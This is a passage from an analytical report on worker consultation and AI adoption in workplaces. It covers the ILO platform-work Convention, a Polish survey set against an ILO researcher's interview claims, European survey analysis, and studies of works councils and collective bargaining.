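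The Convention does less for labellers' pay. It guarantees the minimum wage to platform workers who are employees, but governments need only consider whether to extend it to the self-employed. An independent contractor who earns $2 an hour would therefore gain no right to higher pay. The Convention may not cover labellers employed by an outsourcing company unless a platform organises their work.

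The Convention takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, in June 2027 at the earliest. BWI's *Mauritius* reports that the country's union leaders met the labour minister in September to press for ratification.

The Conference adopted no comparable standard for other workplaces. According to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026), it also passed non-binding resolutions on gender equality and on social dialogue. IndustriALL, a global union federation, says employers argued that gender bias in AI belonged only in the platform discussion, but the workers' delegates kept it in the conclusions on equality. The Wolters Kluwer article proposes using the Convention as a benchmark beyond platforms, because a traditional firm can dismiss workers based on the same kind of score that a delivery app uses.

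### What employers object to

Explaining and reviewing decisions costs money, and a small firm that buys its software may not know how the system arrives at a score. The Convention limits the cost by requiring explanations only on request and reviews only for the most serious decisions. Being able to explain a score also helps the firm, which otherwise cannot tell whether the score is right. In the OECD survey, nearly two-thirds of managers who used such tools had at least one concern about their trustworthiness.

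A more serious objection is that suppliers update AI tools so often that a works council approving every version would always be behind. International rules take even longer to agree, as Convention No. 193 did, with several years of negotiation. One answer is to agree on how the tools may be used instead of approving each version. A rule against ranking individual agents, for instance, would still apply when the employer bought a new model. The Convention similarly regulates automated systems without mentioning AI.

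Employers may also lose less from a delay than they fear. *The impact of GenAI on jobs and work organization*, a review of empirical evidence, found that workers report saving a few per cent of their working hours, but measured output has not yet increased. If a firm stood to save 3% of its hours, three months of consultation would mean giving up less than 1% of a year's working time. This argument weakens as the tools improve and the savings grow.

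Platforms also worry about flexibility, as they rely on people who can work when they choose. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform economy?* says that the Convention bans neither self-employment nor any particular business model, and leaves governments considerable freedom in applying it. They may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where special problems arise, after consulting both sides. This freedom answers much of the platforms' objection but weakens workers' protection, because a government could ratify the Convention and still let platforms disclose very little about how their systems work.

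## Does the evidence show that consulting workers helps?

So far, the case for worker voice has rested on what workers know about their own jobs. In his ILO interview, Gmyrek adds evidence from a survey of Polish workers. He says generative AI will improve or undermine job quality and productivity depending on whether workplaces introduce it in partnership with workers or without guidance. The survey's published results do not establish this causal claim.

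### What Polish workers reported

*Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy* ("Generative AI and the Polish labour market"; Troszyński, Berg and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey, which was part of the ILO and NASK's study of Polish workplaces. Gmyrek is one of the paper's eight authors. The team surveyed 3,200 people online in December 2024. The workplace results come from the 2,168 respondents who had jobs, and the team weighted their answers to match the Polish workforce by sex, age and occupation.

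Only 9.4% of respondents said their employer had introduced generative AI, while 19% knew of plans to do so, 44.5% said there were none, and 27.2% did not know. Among the 204 people whose employer had introduced it, 46.2% said the employer had consulted staff and 42.5% said it had not. So about 4% of Polish workers had an employer that consulted staff about generative AI. The question didn't define consultation, so respondents could have counted anything from union negotiations to a brief discussion in a team meeting.

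Of the workers surveyed, 68.1% said their employer had issued no guidance on using AI tools, and 79.7% said it had organised no training. Only 2.3% knew of any restrictions, while 46.7% did not know whether there were any. Some workers hardly need rules, such as a bricklayer whose firm has no AI. But 17.3% of workers used AI at work through private accounts, and nearly half of those did so without their employer's knowledge. This supports Gmyrek's remark that the technology is entering workplaces "through the side door". It is a good reason for employers to set clear rules, though they could do that without consulting workers.

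The adoption figures are probably out of date. Poland Insight's *Employers push harder on AI use* reports a later survey of more than 1,500 white-collar employees, in which 41% used AI tools regularly and another 29% occasionally. That survey left out manual workers, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### The interview and the published tables

Gmyrek makes four statements in the interview that can be compared with the published results.

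| Gmyrek's statement | Published result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Where employers consulted staff, most workers used the tools | 79.5% used them | All 204 people whose employer had introduced AI |
| Two-thirds of these workers wanted to use AI more | 66% wanted more | The same 204 people |
| Where there was no such dialogue, 41% were "firmly opposed" | 41.1% did not want AI, including 18.7% who said "definitely not" | 1,964 people whose employer had not introduced AI, or who did not know |
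| 2.1% said their workplace had set clear limits | 2.3% knew of restrictions | All 2,168 workers |

The difference in the last row is trivial, but the others matter. The 79.5% and 66% are figures for all workplaces with AI, including those where the employer consulted nobody. The 41.1% comes from people who mostly had no AI at work to be consulted about. "Firmly" is also inaccurate, because more than half of these opponents chose the milder answer, "rather not".

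Troszyński and colleagues break down the answers in the supplement's detailed tables by occupation, age, sex and exposure to generative AI, but not by consultation. The published figures do not isolate the effect of consultation, though Gmyrek may have seen a breakdown that the team did not publish.

His statement about use is nevertheless true. About 42 of the 204 people did not use their employer's tools or were unsure. If all 42 worked for employers that had consulted staff, 55% of that group would still have used the tools, and if all 42 worked for employers that had not, 52% of that group would have. Most workers therefore used the tools whether or not their employer had consulted staff.

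A published breakdown would not have settled much either, because the groups are small, with about 94 people with consultation and 87 without. If around two-thirds of them wanted more AI, the gap between the groups would have to be roughly 14 percentage points, such as 73% against 59%, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A real difference would have to be nearer 20 points for a survey of this size to detect it four times out of five. Consultation could have a smaller but still useful effect that would probably go undetected.

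Other factors could also explain the contrast between the 66% and the 41.1%. Troszyński and colleagues suggest that practical experience makes people view AI more favourably. The two groups also do different work. In the most exposed occupations, 14% of workers said their employer had introduced AI, compared with 7% in occupations with no exposure. Opposition was highest, at 59%, among farmers, gardeners, foresters and fishers, who may see little use for a chatbot. Employers may also be more willing to introduce AI where their staff already like it.

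### What the interviews add

The team also held 48 individual interviews, mainly with managers and senior officials, and eight focus groups of six people each, with professionals, technicians and office workers. Forty-two of the 48 individual interviews were with regular users of AI. The researchers warn that the results are not representative.

Many of the managers who used AI regularly said they did so on their own initiative. They chose the tools, and their companies cared mainly about the result. Some companies had a formal channel for suggestions, where employees had to explain what a tool was for and estimate its cost. Elsewhere the tools spread informally from one person to a few colleagues and eventually to the whole team. People who seldom used AI spoke more often of systems imposed from above, although they too regarded using generative AI as largely a personal choice.

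In these accounts, much of the adoption fits neither side of Gmyrek's contrast between partnership and imposition. Managers who are free to pick a chatbot may give their staff no say in how it affects their work. When adoption is informal, there is also nothing definite to negotiate until the whole team depends on the tool.

### Accepting AI is not the same as benefiting from it

The survey questions on consultation, use and wanting more AI measured acceptance, not whether the tools made jobs better or raised output. In the earlier example, all ten customer-service agents use the tool whether their employer offers it as a drafting aid or uses it to raise their daily target to 50 messages. The two workplaces would score the same in a survey of use.

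High use can be the wrong measure of success, because workers with real influence will sometimes persuade an employer to restrict a tool or not to buy it, which lowers use. A better study would compare workplaces that introduced the same tool with and without consultation, and track workload, autonomy, errors and staff turnover before and after the tool arrived.

Research on earlier forms of AI suggests why consultation might affect job quality. In a study of Danish employees, Holm and Lorenz found that AI used to direct workers was associated with a tighter pace and less autonomy, while AI in highly skilled occupations was associated with better skills. Staff could negotiate how their employer uses AI, but the study did not test whether such negotiation changes the outcome.

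### European evidence on employees' influence

The strongest quantitative evidence comes from a much larger survey, the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Henseke (2026) analysed it in *From Exposure to Adoption* and found that 12% of workers used generative AI at work. Henseke measured employees' influence by averaging their answers to four questions: how often managers consulted them before setting objectives, how often they helped to improve work processes, whether they could influence important decisions, and whether they could apply their own ideas.

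People in more exposed occupations were more likely to use AI, and Henseke found that this link was stronger among employees with more influence. When two employees in the same occupational group differ in influence by one standard deviation, the gap in their AI use is 1.6 percentage points wider for each standard deviation of higher exposure in their occupation. The effect is modest but not negligible, since only 12% of workers use AI at all.

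Henseke adjusted the figure for education, training, type of task and workplace size. When Henseke considered all the factors together, workplace size and employees' control over the order, method and speed of their own tasks no longer made a clear difference, but influence over wider decisions still did. This fits Gmyrek's view that workers need a say in how the organisation uses technology, as well as some freedom in their own daily work.

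But the results do not show that influence causes people to use AI. The survey asked about influence in general, not about consultation on AI. Henseke's analysis accounts for firm size, but the survey has no measure of how well managers run the firm. A well-managed company may consult its staff and also buy better tools and encourage people to try them. If so, good management, rather than consultation, would explain the higher use of AI. This is a serious possibility. Bick and colleagues, whom Henseke cites, found that workers use AI more where personnel management is better, because those employers encourage its use more.

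The pattern also disappears in comparisons between countries. Once Henseke accounted for how many people worked with computers, the link between exposure and use was not significantly stronger in countries where employees had more influence on average. Workplace training did make a difference across countries. A comparison of only 35 countries is a weak test, but the result matters for advice to governments, because they can legislate for consultation more easily than they can change the habits of individual managers.

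Henseke also did not find that using AI had changed people's jobs much. Users were more likely than others to report that technology had removed some of their tasks or created new ones. But when he compared occupations across countries, using a method designed to separate the effect of AI from changes already under way, he found no clear effect on either. The interviews took place mainly in the first half of 2024, so larger effects may have appeared since. Even if workers' influence does increase the use of AI, that doesn't mean they benefit from it.

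### What unions and works councils can change

Case studies come closer to what Gmyrek means by social dialogue, because they follow negotiations about AI itself. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, an ILO working paper by Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), covers cases from Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas, ranging from national talks to individual workplaces. Such studies can show how worker representatives try to influence an employer's plans, but they are less suited to measuring the average effect of consulting workers, since places with active negotiations probably also have stronger unions or more willing employers.

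Germany is a favourable setting for consultation because its works councils have legal rights over technology. According to *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management*, a 2026 study of German companies, requiring a works council's approval for AI in personnel management can help protect employees' interests. But companies or suppliers may play down a product's AI features to avoid the council's scrutiny, and some functions fall outside the jurisdiction of local councils. Participants in the study's group discussions often could not agree on what counted as AI. An agreement that covers any software used to rank or monitor staff would be harder to avoid than one that covers only "AI".

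Consultation can also be a formality. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), a study of designers of digital products, found that employers promoted AI as a way to increase efficiency but rarely evaluated whether it did so. The study warns that involving workers can become "participation washing" unless it is linked to worker organisation and collective bargaining. Customer-service agents would truthfully report being consulted if, for example, their employer asked which drafting tool they preferred after it had already decided to raise their targets.

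This evidence supports a narrower claim than Gmyrek's. Worker representatives with legal rights can sometimes protect employees, but how much they achieve depends on what they have the power to decide and when they become involved. A works council that can refuse a scoring system before the employer buys it has much more influence than a focus group consulted after the purchase.

### Workers whom social dialogue does not reach

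Even effective negotiation helps only the workers it covers. Many workplaces have no union, and informal workers often have no recognised employer to negotiate with. In the European survey, 15% of workers were self-employed. Where unions exist, they may lack the expertise to question a supplier's claims. OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements* stresses that effective dialogue on AI depends on the capacity of workers' organisations. It points them to two databases run by international union federations, where negotiators can look up clauses that others have already agreed. This can save a small union a good deal of work.

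Generative AI mostly affects office work, and informal jobs are seldom in offices. Gmyrek and colleagues also found much lower exposure in low-income countries than in high-income ones. These facts make the problem smaller than it looks, but rich countries also have exposed workers without unions, and data labellers who work through online platforms depend on AI for their income whatever their exposure score.

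A better reply is that governments can give everyone some rights by law, and unions, where they exist, can negotiate improvements. The ILO's new convention on platform work is an example. When the International Labour Conference debated the subject in June 2025, the United States, China and the employers' group argued that regulating algorithmic systems went beyond the ILO's mandate, according to Tech Policy Press' *The ILO Debate on Algorithmic Management Will Define Worker Rights*. But the Conference adopted the convention a year later. Where the convention applies, a self-employed courier whose account is closed by an algorithm will not need a union to use the right to an explanation.

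Negotiation helped to produce these rights, so social dialogue can benefit people who never take part in it. Still, the courier can only get an explanation of a decision and challenge it after it has cost them their income, and has no say in the rules the software uses. To gain that say, platform workers would need their own representatives, with a right to negotiate before the platform introduces the system.
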